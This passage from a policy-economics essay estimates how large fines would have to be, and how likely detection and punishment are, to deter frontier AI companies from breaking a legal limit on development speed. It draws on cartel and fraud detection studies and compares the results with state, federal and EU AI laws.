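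Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so if labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up.

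If Cotra is right, a company whose best model is much better than its rivals' has something like a larger research staff than they could hire. But a rival that builds or copies an equally good model gets the same benefit, so faster research widens the gap in capability between two companies without necessarily adding to the months between them. If research becomes twice as fast, a developer six months behind lacks what used to be a year's worth of progress. If it becomes ten times as fast, the developer lacks what used to be five years' worth, even though it will still reach the same point six months later.

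Gan's model has the same pattern. Capability reaches its halfway point after 15 of the 18 months, so a rival three months behind the leader has only about half the capability needed when the leader finishes. Yet with a sensitivity of 0.075, that three-month lead raises the leader's chance of winning only from 33 to 39 percent. Someone who expects the leader to use the gap to take over whole markets or block its rivals would choose a far higher sensitivity.

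The record so far gives less support to the idea that leads are permanent. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates of the longest programming tasks that successive models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. GPT-4 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks in February 2026, so the length doubled about every five months. All the earlier leaders on the list came from OpenAI, but Anthropic's Opus doubled the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was two months old. OpenAI lost the lead with that one release, after about three years at or near the front.

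Commercial leads have changed hands too. Todd (2026) explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue pays for more computing power, which should help the leader stay in front. OpenAI had this advantage in 2023, after ChatGPT made it famous. But by Todd's count, Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold, and by July 2026 investors valued Anthropic more highly. Anthropic may now have the advantage, but OpenAI's experience is a reason to doubt that it will last.

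Competitors also copy one another. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 followed about four months later. Open-weight models have since tended to trail the best closed models by months rather than years. Some of the catching up comes from distillation, and some from published papers and employees who change jobs. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would be useful to others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

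Copying limits how long a head start can last. In Gan's model, if every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. If publication or copying takes four months, no lead can be much longer than four months. A developer can lengthen that delay by keeping its best model for internal use. It would lose sales, but a company that thought it was close to winning might accept the loss.

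Changes of leader and quick imitation suggest a fairly low sensitivity, perhaps no higher than Gan's 0.075. But this evidence comes mostly from years when AI systems contributed little to research, so a director who expects self-improvement to change the race can dismiss it. A four-month lead over two evenly matched rivals adds 7 percentage points to the chance of winning with Gan's sensitivity, and 44 with a sensitivity of 0.48.

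## The chance that a violation is detected and punished

The punishment probability is the product of four chances,

p = d × v × t × a,

where d is the chance of detection, v the chance of proving a violation that inspectors have detected, t the chance of punishing a proven violation in time, and a the chance that the penalty survives appeal. Each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Clear evidence helps at every step, so multiplying the four overall success rates would give too low an answer.

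Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of noticing illicit training that continues for a year. They miss it in all 12 months with a probability of 0.9¹², or 28 percent, so d is about 0.7. The company says the training was permitted safety research, and prosecutors win 60 percent of such cases. The case also takes so long that the race may finish first. As in the earlier example, the company has a 40 percent chance of winning after the violation. If its directors expect a winner to be too powerful to punish, t is 0.6. Courts then uphold 80 percent of penalties. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the total falls:

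0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.20.

Inspectors here catch seven violations in ten, yet the company has a four in five chance of paying nothing. Perfect detection would raise the total only to 0.29, which reduces the required fine for a gain of 100 from about 500 to about 350. Making sure that punishment always came in time would reduce it to about 300. (If appeal courts tend to cut fines rather than cancel them, a is the average share of the fine that survives.)

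No frontier developer has yet faced a binding speed limit, so nobody can measure these factors for AI. The closest evidence comes from other offences that companies commit in secret for money.

### Cartels

Companies that secretly agree to fix prices break the law for as long as the agreement lasts, much like a developer that runs illicit research for months. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that American federal authorities had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of catching such a cartel in any given year. They based this on how long the cartels in Department of Justice cases had lasted. Their model assumes that new cartels form at a constant rate and that each existing cartel has the same chance of ending at any moment, whatever its age. Under these assumptions, if cartels last six years on average, about one in six ends each year.

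But cartels also collapse on their own. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, point out that the model measures the yearly chance of a cartel ending for any reason, so it gives only an upper limit on the chance of getting caught. Suppose 15 percent of cartels end each year. If none collapse on their own, the authorities catch 15 percent a year and eventually catch them all. If the authorities catch only 1 percent a year and the other 14 percent collapse, they eventually catch about one cartel in 15. The cartels in the court records would have the same average lifetime in both cases. Several economists, including Harrington in an earlier paper, had treated 15 percent as the chance of being caught.

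The newest estimate is somewhat higher. Galano and García Oré (2026), in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, applied Bryant and Eckard's method to 44 cartels that Peru's competition authority had punished. These had lasted 3.5 years on average, which implies a yearly detection rate of 25 percent, with a range of 18 to 31 percent. This too is an upper limit. The earlier estimates they review, for the United States and Europe, run from 10 to 23 percent. For one of these, the economist Peter Ormosi adapted a method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals again. He applied it to the European Union's cartel cases and put the yearly chance of detection between 10 and 20 percent.

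Short-lived cartels can make enforcement look better than it is. Peru's earlier competition law allowed criminal prosecution, and the cartels punished under it were much shorter-lived than those punished later. The model therefore estimates a yearly detection rate of 61 percent for that period and 17 percent afterward. But fear of prosecution may have broken up cartels sooner without the authority catching a larger share of them.

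Peru's competition authority is also one of the few regulators that set fines with Becker's formula. In the cases where the probability of detection it assumed is known, the average was 54 percent. If the true probability was 25 percent, the fines were less than half as large as deterrence required.

A yearly detection rate may overstate the chance of catching an AI developer, which might need only a few months of extra research to get the head start it wants. At 15 percent a year, a cartel that lasts six years has a 62 percent chance of being caught at some point, but one that lasts six months has only an 8 percent chance.

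Enforcement can still work when detection is unlikely. *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement* (Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi) uses evidence from the time when cartels were legal to estimate what companies would do if nobody enforced the law. Its best estimate is that enforcement prevents two thirds of the harm that cartels could cause, and even under cautious assumptions the figure is at least half. Presumably many companies expect to gain so little from fixing prices that a modest chance of an ordinary fine deters them. It would not deter a developer that believed it was competing for trillions of dollars.

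### Accounting fraud

Auditors and securities regulators often aren't the ones who catch companies that mislead investors, though that is partly their job. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended heavily on employees, journalists and industry regulators. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward.

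The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001 made it possible to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. New auditors, journalists and investors examined Andersen's former clients far more closely than other companies. Before the collapse, those clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, so any extra fraud found among them was probably the kind that ordinary scrutiny misses. For example, if closer scrutiny exposed fraud at 3 percent of the former clients, and ordinary scrutiny exposed it at only 1 percent of other companies, ordinary scrutiny would be finding at most a third of cases.

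The real data also give a detection rate of about a third, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. Even the intense scrutiny must have missed some frauds, so the true rate is probably lower. Because the companies settled these cases before a verdict, the figure covers detection but not proof.

Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, instead models a chief executive's decision whether to raise the share price by misstating earnings, and fits the model to companies that later corrected their accounts. The estimated chance of detection is 13.9 percent over five years, or about 3 percent a year. An executive who is caught loses an average of 8.5 percent of their retirement wealth, so the expected cost of cheating is small.

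The chance of punishment can be lower still. *The Prevalence and Costs of Financial Misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Koski and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical model built from regulators' past enforcement actions to estimate that 22.3 percent of listed companies are misrepresenting their finances in an average year. Another version of the study, *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues), calculates that regulators eventually punish only 3.5 percent of the companies that start. Its definition of misrepresentation covers anything regulators could punish, including cases too minor to pursue, so failure to act on detected violations doesn't fully explain the gap between a detection rate of a third and a punishment rate of 3.5 percent. The gap still suggests that a detection rate can be a poor guide to the chance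 of a penalty.

Managers can also come out ahead after being caught. According to *Does Financial Reporting Misconduct Pay Off Even When Discovered?*, 32.9 percent of the top managers whose misconduct was discovered still gained from it overall. The share was 8.1 percent among those who faced enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main American securities regulator, and 43.5 percent among those whose companies only had to correct their accounts.

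### What inspectors could see at an AI company

A securities regulator has thousands of companies to watch, but there are only about five American frontier developers, so a government could keep several inspectors inside each one. METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of what outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. A company with something to hide would cooperate less, although a law could require it to grant the same access.

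Large new facilities are the easiest violations to see. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that a data center is mostly detectable if it holds the equivalent of at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming nobody tries to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment visible from space. They rely mainly on one test, in which a program examining satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

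Sales records help too. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal what it is computing.

A frontier developer's violation is harder to detect when it uses chips the company already has. Suppose a company with the equivalent of a million H100s wants to double its research from 5 to 10 percent of its computing power, which would take another 50,000 chips. A new site of that size would be five times as large as the smallest that satellites can reliably find. But the company could instead take the chips away from customers without changing anything an outsider would notice, so only someone with information from inside the company could detect the violation.

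*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, that the models have the properties the rules require, that all the work in known data centers is accounted for, and that there are no hidden data centers. The paper is about agreements between states, but a regulator of companies would need the same checks. All four have to succeed, so the regime is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would find 90 percent of hidden data centers but only 30 percent of illicit work in known ones, a company that can choose how to cheat would use a known data center and face a 30 percent chance of detection.

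Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to become the weakest part of an international regime, because dangerous systems will need fewer chips as methods improve. For a large company under domestic law, the weakest part is more likely to be checking how it uses chips that regulators already know about.

Several methods can check for the same violation. Baker and colleagues describe six: security features built into chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Three independent methods that each catch 40 percent of violations would together catch 78 percent. They would catch fewer if they shared a weakness, such as relying on records the company keeps.

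Chip accounting uses some of these tools to compare the computing a data center has done with the work its owner has declared. A gap would show that the chips had done undeclared work. Much of the equipment for this did not exist in 2025, or nobody had tested it against a determined cheat. Programs that rely on people need far less preparation, but Baker and colleagues warn that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 50 employees know and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With ten employees it is 18 percent, and it would presumably be lower in practice, because the company would choose the ten it trusted most.

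In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies divide their computing power, if the government was willing to impose harsh penalties. The group would still prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees.

Harsh penalties can also deter the people who know most about a violation from reporting it. In 1996, Peru began offering immunity from fines to cartel members who confessed, but they could still face criminal charges. Nobody applied until after a 2008 law removed the criminal offence. Other things also changed in those years, but the episode suggests that employees who took part in a violation will need protection from every penalty they might face, including prosecution.

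The wording of a rule also affects the chance of proving a violation. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects involve both. It therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, with a few exceptions. An auditor would then mostly have to check whether the company had published the work. A temporary pause on all frontier training would be even easier to check, because regulators could require the company to use all its computing power to serve customers. A lower standard of proof would also make convictions easier, but it would punish honest developers more often.

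Inspectors also need an incentive to search thoroughly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which private regulators oversee AI companies. If the government pays these regulators only for the violations they catch, a regulator good enough to deter every violation earns nothing. The paper recommends paying regulators regularly and withholding the money if they miss a violation they should have found.

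### Acting before it is too late

An inspector who discovers a violation after the company has already used its head start may have little left to protect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines this problem for two countries that agree to pause AI development while continuing safety research. In the main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, before the cost of monitoring. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program, and the cheat is left in a race worth only 1.0. With a probability p of timely detection, cheating is worth

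3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p,

which falls to 2.5 when p is 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.

Nobody pays a fine in this example, but the rival's restart takes away the 0.7 that the cheating country hoped to gain and another 1.5 on top. This has the same effect as confiscating the gain and adding a fine about twice as large, which is why such a modest chance of detection can deter cheating. But a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success.

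The time available for a response also shrinks as a pause continues. Gan's weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a paused leader. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep adding computing power. A secret program that began a year into the pause would need 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. If inspectors kept working at the same rate, their chance of discovering the program in time would therefore fall from 32 percent to 24 percent after one year and 17 percent after two.

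Keeping the chance at 32 percent for two years would take about twice as much monitoring. In Gan's example, the countries stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after about 19 months, or after 11 months if the restart takes two months.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. When Gan uses the much greater danger of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leading country fears a race too much to restart during the first six months. Its threat to restart is then empty, and no amount of monitoring deters the other side.

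Companies would probably leave a regulator less time than countries would, because the leading developers are closer together. If the follower in Gan's analysis has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A company's rivals also can't respond to a violation as a country can, because the law still binds them when the violator is caught. The government could release them from the limit, but that would restart the race the limit was meant to prevent. If the authorities can only impose a fine and the violator keeps its gain, the fine must be about three times the gain to deter a violation that has a 32 percent chance of being punished.

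A court can still collect a fine years after the violation if the company has lost the race or remains an ordinary business. Delay weakens deterrence most when directors believe that courts will be unable to make the winner pay.

### A range for a frontier developer

The table gives three sets of judgments about a company that secretly shifts existing computing power into forbidden research. The detection figures are loosely based on the evidence above, but the other factors are guesses.

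| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors detect the violation | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| The government proves it | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Punishment comes in time | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| The penalty survives appeal | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Punishment probability | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The low value, 10 percent, fits a regulator that relies on occasional audits and on what the company chooses to report. It would detect violations at about the rate estimated for corporate fraud, and the company would have a good chance of successfully arguing that the research was allowed. Cartel studies give similar totals for a year of offending. A regulator with only five companies to watch ought to do better than regulators do with misreporting companies, of which they punish 3.5 percent, a rate that would otherwise support a lower value.

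The middle value, 25 percent, applies if inspectors work inside the company all year and can compare its computing records with its declared projects. They would notice most violations of any size, but the government would still have to persuade a court, before the company wins the race, that a disputed project broke the rules.

The high value of 50 percent assumes that nearly everything goes well: employees can report violations safely, chip accounting works, the rule is simple enough to leave little room for argument, and the regulator can impose a penalty within weeks. The chance might be even higher for a secret new data center with tens of thousands of chips, but a company that can use its existing chips doesn't need to build one.

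The probability of punishment would be hard to raise much above 50 percent. Reaching 50 percent already requires the four steps to succeed about 84 percent of the time on average, and reaching 90 percent would require each step to succeed more than 97 percent of the time.

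## Calculating the required fine and comparing it with revenue, assets and the law

The range of 10 to 50 percent for the punishment probability is the last number that Becker's formula needs. Consider a company worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its offer price, with two rivals that are level with it. Half its value is its ordinary business, and the other half is a one-in-three chance at a $2.25 trillion prize. If it breaks the limit and gets a year ahead, its chance of winning rises from 33 to 55 percent at Gan's contest sensitivity, or by 21.8 percentage points before rounding. The gain from violation is then

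G = 0.218 × $2.25 trillion = $491 billion.

Dividing this by the probability of punishment, p, gives a required fine of $4.9 trillion if p is 10 percent, $2.0 trillion at 25 percent and $1.0 trillion at 50 percent. Even the lowest figure is about two thirds of what the company is worth.

Gaining a year's head start would require a company to do at least four times as much research as the law allowed, because computing power doubles every six months in Gan's model. A one-month head start is much easier to hide, but it adds only 1.7 percentage points to the chance of winning, for a gain of $38 billion. The table also includes a developer whose directors privately think the prize is worth $20 trillion.

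| Prize and head start | Gain | Required fine at 10 percent | At 25 percent | At 50 percent | Years of revenue, at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.25 trillion, one month | $38 billion | $380 billion | $152 billion | $76 billion | 3.5 |
| $2.25 trillion, one year | $491 billion | $4.9 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion | 45 |
| $20 trillion, one month | $337 billion | $3.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 31 |
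| $20 trillion, one year | $4.4 trillion | $44 trillion | $17 trillion | $8.7 trillion | 397 |

The last column uses Anthropic's revenue of about $44 billion a year. At that rate, a $2.0 trillion fine would take all of the company's revenue for about 45 years, leaving nothing for staff or suppliers. If revenue grew to the $200 billion a year that Anthropic reportedly hopes for by the end of the decade, the fine would equal about ten years of revenue.

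These figures leave out several smaller effects. Reaching the prize a year sooner is worth about $60 billion more at Gan's discount rate. But the company would be worth $1.99 trillion after getting ahead, so each percentage point the violation adds to the chance of a catastrophe costs it about $20 billion. Five extra points would reduce the gain to about $390 billion, and 25 would eliminate it. If the authorities could take back half the gain from a company they caught, the required fine at a 25 percent chance of being caught would fall from $1.96 trillion to $1.72 trillion. If they instead took back none of the gain and collected the fine three years late, it would rise to $2.6 trillion. None of these effects changes the scale of the required fine, except for a director who thinks the violation itself is very dangerous.

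### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the required fine changes when one input varies at a time. The baseline fine is $1.96 trillion, which assumes a $2.25 trillion prize, a one-year head start and a 25 percent probability of punishment. The ranges come from the earlier estimates.

| Input | Range | Required fine | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment probability | 50 to 10 percent | $1.0 trillion to $4.9 trillion | 5 |
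| Prize | $1.6 trillion to $20 trillion | $1.4 trillion to $17 trillion | 13 |
| Head start | 1 to 12 months | $0.15 trillion to $2.0 trillion | 13 |
| Contest sensitivity per month | 0.01 to 0.48 | $0.24 trillion to $5.9 trillion | 24 |

Over these ranges, the required fine depends most on the contest sensitivity. A director who thinks a six-month lead would almost settle the race would expect to gain $1.5 trillion from a one-year lead, even with the prize implied by the share price.

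The size of the prize matters more if the regulator takes the most ambitious forecasts seriously. A developer that expects to keep a tenth of world output forever values the prize at $133 trillion. The required fine is then $116 trillion, nearly a year of world output.

Errors in the prize and the sensitivity also multiply. For the same violation and the same inspectors, a prize of $1.6 trillion and a sensitivity of 0.01 give a required fine of about $170 billion, while a prize of $20 trillion and a sensitivity of 0.48 give $53 trillion. A legislature that wanted to write one number into law would have to choose from a range whose top is about 300 times its bottom.

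The probability of punishment has the narrowest range, and unfortunately it is the input a government controls most directly. Even certain punishment would only divide the required fine by 4, whereas inspectors who stopped a violation when it had gained the company one month instead of twelve would divide it by 13. A government with a limited budget may therefore gain more from frequent checks than from better evidence for a trial.

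### What the law allows

No American or European law yet limits how fast a company may develop AI, so existing fines are for other violations, mostly failures to publish or report. They still give an idea of the amounts legislators consider normal.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 allow $3 million for violations after the first. The gain of $491 billion is 491,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

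The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day, so a state could perhaps charge a company with several violations at once. But to reach a fine of $2.0 trillion at $3 million per violation, the state would have to prove about 650,000 violations.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can owe fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The maximum rises to 7 percent or €35 million for banned practices, which are unrelated to the speed of research. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* explains that these practices include social scoring and some uses of emotion recognition. On revenue of $44 billion, 3 percent is $1.3 billion and 7 percent is $3.1 billion.

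Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover makes it much smaller for a company that is growing quickly. Anthropic took in $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, and at that rate 3 percent of a year's revenue was $100 million. Alphabet, an established company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum for the same offence would be about $12 billion, even if its AI models earned less than Anthropic's. To fine the company in the example $2.0 trillion, the EU would have to raise the limit from 3 percent of turnover to about 4,500 percent.

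The largest daily fine is in a bill that Congress has not passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of civil penalty:

- A large developer that trains or runs a frontier model without registering owes $10,000 a day.
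- A developer that breaks the rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports owes up to $1 million per violation per day.
- A developer that defies an emergency order owes up to $10 million per violation per day.

A year without registration would cost $3.65 million, about 44 minutes of revenue for the company in the example. A year at the highest rate, $10 million a day, would cost $3.65 billion, or 0.74 percent of the gain. At that rate, each day's penalty would equal about two hours' revenue. To reach $2.0 trillion over a year, the penalty would have to be $5.4 billion a day, or the government would have to prove more than 500 separate violations every day.

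The duties in the bill grow with the size of the developer, but the maximum fines do not. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a top tier for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company that barely qualifies for this tier faces the same maximum fine of $1 million a day as one with ten times the revenue.

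The $10 million rate would also be hard to apply to secret research. It applies only after the Secretary of Commerce has found that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk and has served the company with an order to stop or restrict its work. A company that had secretly used too many chips for research would owe nothing at this rate for the months before the order. It might owe $1 million a day for breaking its own published safety plan or for leaving the work out of its quarterly reports on internal risks. If the government could show ten such violations a day, the yearly total would again be $3.65 billion.

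Punishing even an open refusal to obey for a full year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. The provisional order comes first and lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after finding again that the danger is imminent.

Other parts of the U.S. House bill would do more than the fine. Unless it provides otherwise, an emergency order would also cover later models that the developer trains largely on the forbidden one, so the company would lose part of what it had gained. The government could also ask a court for an injunction without proving irreparable harm. A company that ignored the injunction would risk fines for contempt of court, which the bill does not cap. People who willfully defied the emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years.

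Congress has since received stronger proposals. Representative Lori Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare these two bills with a draft of the SAFE AI Act in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They find that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and they rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Only this bill comes close to a speed limit, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, order companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. Its sponsors promised civil penalties when they announced the outline, but gave no amount (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

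The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from enforcing laws such as SB 53 against developers, but according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. A company might therefore owe penalties to both the federal government and several states for the same conduct. The state penalties would add a few million dollars to a few billion, which makes no practical difference to a company that expects to gain $491 billion.

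| Law or proposal | Maximum fine | Amount for the company in the example | Share of the $491 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | $0 | 0 |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.0002 percent |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | $3 million per later violation | $3 million | 0.0006 percent |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), reporting and audits | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million a year | 0.07 percent |
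| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of turnover | $1.3 billion | 0.27 percent |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7 percent of turnover | $3.1 billion | 0.63 percent |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | $3.65 billion a year | 0.74 percent |

The fines come closer to matching the gain from a smaller violation, but they remain far too low. If a month of forbidden research gained the company one month in the race, defying an emergency order for 30 days would bring in $38 billion and cost $300 million in fines. The fine would be less than 1 percent of the gain, even if the company were certain to be punished.

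Victims could also sue. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that ordinary liability law would add damages for a serious incident to the penalties, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. After a disaster, damages could be far larger than any fine in the table. But a company that secretly trains a model and hurts nobody owes no damages, even if it took an enormous risk. And the company could not pay the damages for a true catastrophe, just as it could not pay a trillion-dollar fine.

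### What a company could pay

A legislature could solve part of the problem by setting a much larger fine in law, but this works only up to a point. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which is about people who can't afford to pay for the accidents they cause. Someone with $10,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage treats the liability as $10,000, since that is all they can lose. Raising the liability to $1 million gives that person no further reason to be careful.

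The same applies to a fine. If the government can collect at most A, any fine above A deters only as much as A does. A violation therefore stays profitable, whatever fine the law sets, unless

p ≥ G/A.

The company in the example has a market value of $1.5 trillion, but a court could not collect that much. Market value is what investors will pay for a share of the company's future, and most of that future depends on research staff who can resign. The company also rents, rather than owns, much of its computing power. A court could auction the models, but the buyer would get a system that the government had considered too dangerous to build on that schedule.

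Cash is much easier to take, and Anthropic has about $250 billion of it, based on its October balance plus the money from its share sale, before subtracting what it has spent since. Few companies in history could have paid a fine that large. But it is only half the gain from a one-year head start, so a fine limited to the company's cash would not deter the violation even if the government caught every cheater.

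| Amount the government can collect | Lowest punishment probability that deters a one-month head start | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 76 percent | Impossible | Impossible |
| $250 billion | 15 percent | 96 percent | Impossible |
| $1 trillion | 4 percent | 24 percent | 49 percent |

Fines could therefore work fairly well against small violations by rich companies, if the law allowed fines of hundreds of billions of dollars. They work badly against start-ups. If Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion, had a real chance at the prize, it could pay at most a small fraction of the required fine. A rich company might try to put itself in the same position by moving forbidden research into a subsidiary with few assets. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, since its emergency orders bind a developer's affiliates and successors as well as the developer.

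The company might also raise money for the fine by selling new shares. After a successful violation it would be worth $1.99 trillion, so it could in principle pay $500 billion by selling a quarter of itself to new investors. A fine of $1.99 trillion would leave the old shareholders with nothing, which is the most any fine can take from them. Even that fine deters the violation only if the probability of punishment is at least 491/1,991, or 24.7 percent. The middle estimate of 25 percent is barely high enough. Raising the money would also require investors to put nearly $2 trillion into a company that the government has just punished. Anthropic's record share sale raised about 6 percent of that.

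Taking a company's shares could deter its directors more than a cash fine would. Directors who think the prize is worth $20 trillion also think their company would be worth $11.8 trillion after the violation, so giving up its shares to pay a $2 trillion fine would feel to them like losing $11.8 trillion. Since they gain $4.4 trillion by cheating successfully, this threat deters them if the probability of punishment is at least 37 percent. Comparing their private gain with the cash value of the fine would make them seem impossible to deter. But 37 percent is still well above the middle estimate, and the directors would have to believe that the government would carry out the threat.

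### What happens after a ruinous fine

There are good reasons to doubt that a fine would work. A fine of a few billion dollars does little harm to a large company. Facebook's shares rose in July 2019 on news that it would pay $5 billion over privacy violations, because investors had feared something worse. But a fine of hundreds of billions would affect many people who had no part in the violation.

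The share price would start to fall before the company paid the fine. If investors saw a 25 percent chance of a $500 billion fine, they would pay about $125 billion less for the company, or 8 percent of its $1.5 trillion value. With a larger threat, the fall could cause further losses, as employees paid largely in shares looked for other jobs and customers worried about relying on a supplier that might disappear. If these losses cut the company's value from $1.99 trillion to $1 trillion, it would have to sell half of itself, rather than a quarter, to raise $500 billion. Beyond some point, a bigger fine could therefore bring in less money.

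In an American liquidation, a penalty that doesn't compensate the government for a loss ranks behind the claims of ordinary creditors. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing power. If it went bankrupt, they could rent the capacity to others, but they would claim compensation for whatever they lost. If they could establish claims for half of what they were promised, they would receive $138 billion of the $250 billion in cash before the government received anything. Lenders that had financed chips and data centers would have claims too.

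Officials would face heavy pressure to accept less. Eric Holder, then the American attorney general, told the Senate in 2013 that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them, since criminal charges could damage the economy. A frontier developer might be even harder to punish. If government agencies and hospitals use its models every day, bankruptcy could interrupt their work. It would also scatter the staff and put the models up for sale, perhaps to a buyer the government trusted even less. A government that sees itself in a race with China would be reluctant to ruin one of its own leading developers.

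Directors can foresee all of this when they decide whether to cheat. If a law sets a fine of $2 trillion but they expect the government to settle for $100 billion, a violation with a 25 percent chance of punishment costs them $25 billion on average, about 5 percent of the gain. A mandatory minimum would make the threat more believable, although the legislature could repeal it. The existing laws and the FRONTIER Act mostly set only maximums, so courts or regulators can impose much less.

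### When a fine is too large for honest companies

A very large fine can also fail by frightening companies that intend to obey, because an inspector might mistake their permitted research for forbidden research. This matters most for a voluntary agreement such as the White House Accord, since a company that fears being wrongly fined can stay out.

Suppose that membership is worth M to a company and obeying the rules costs C. An honest member has a probability w of paying the fine by mistake, so it expects M − C − wF. If staying outside is worth zero, the company joins only if

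F < (M − C)/w.

To keep members honest, the fine must also make cheating unprofitable. Since honest members sometimes pay too, only the difference between the two probabilities deters, and the condition is

F > G/(p − w).

For example, suppose membership is worth 0.48 and obeying the rules costs 0.20. A company that cheats saves that 0.20, makes another 0.35 from the forbidden work and spends 0.10 hiding it, so G is 0.45. Suppose also that inspectors punish half of all cheats and 6 percent of honest members. To work, the fine must be more than 0.45/(0.50 − 0.06), or 1.02, to stop cheating, and less than (0.48 − 0.20)/0.06, or 4.67, for honest companies to join.

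Weak enforcement raises the minimum fine and can close this gap. If inspectors punish only a quarter of cheats, the minimum rises from 1.02 to 2.37. If they punish fewer than about 16 percent, it exceeds the maximum of 4.67, and no fine can both attract members and keep them honest. The regulator then has to improve its inspections or make membership more valuable.

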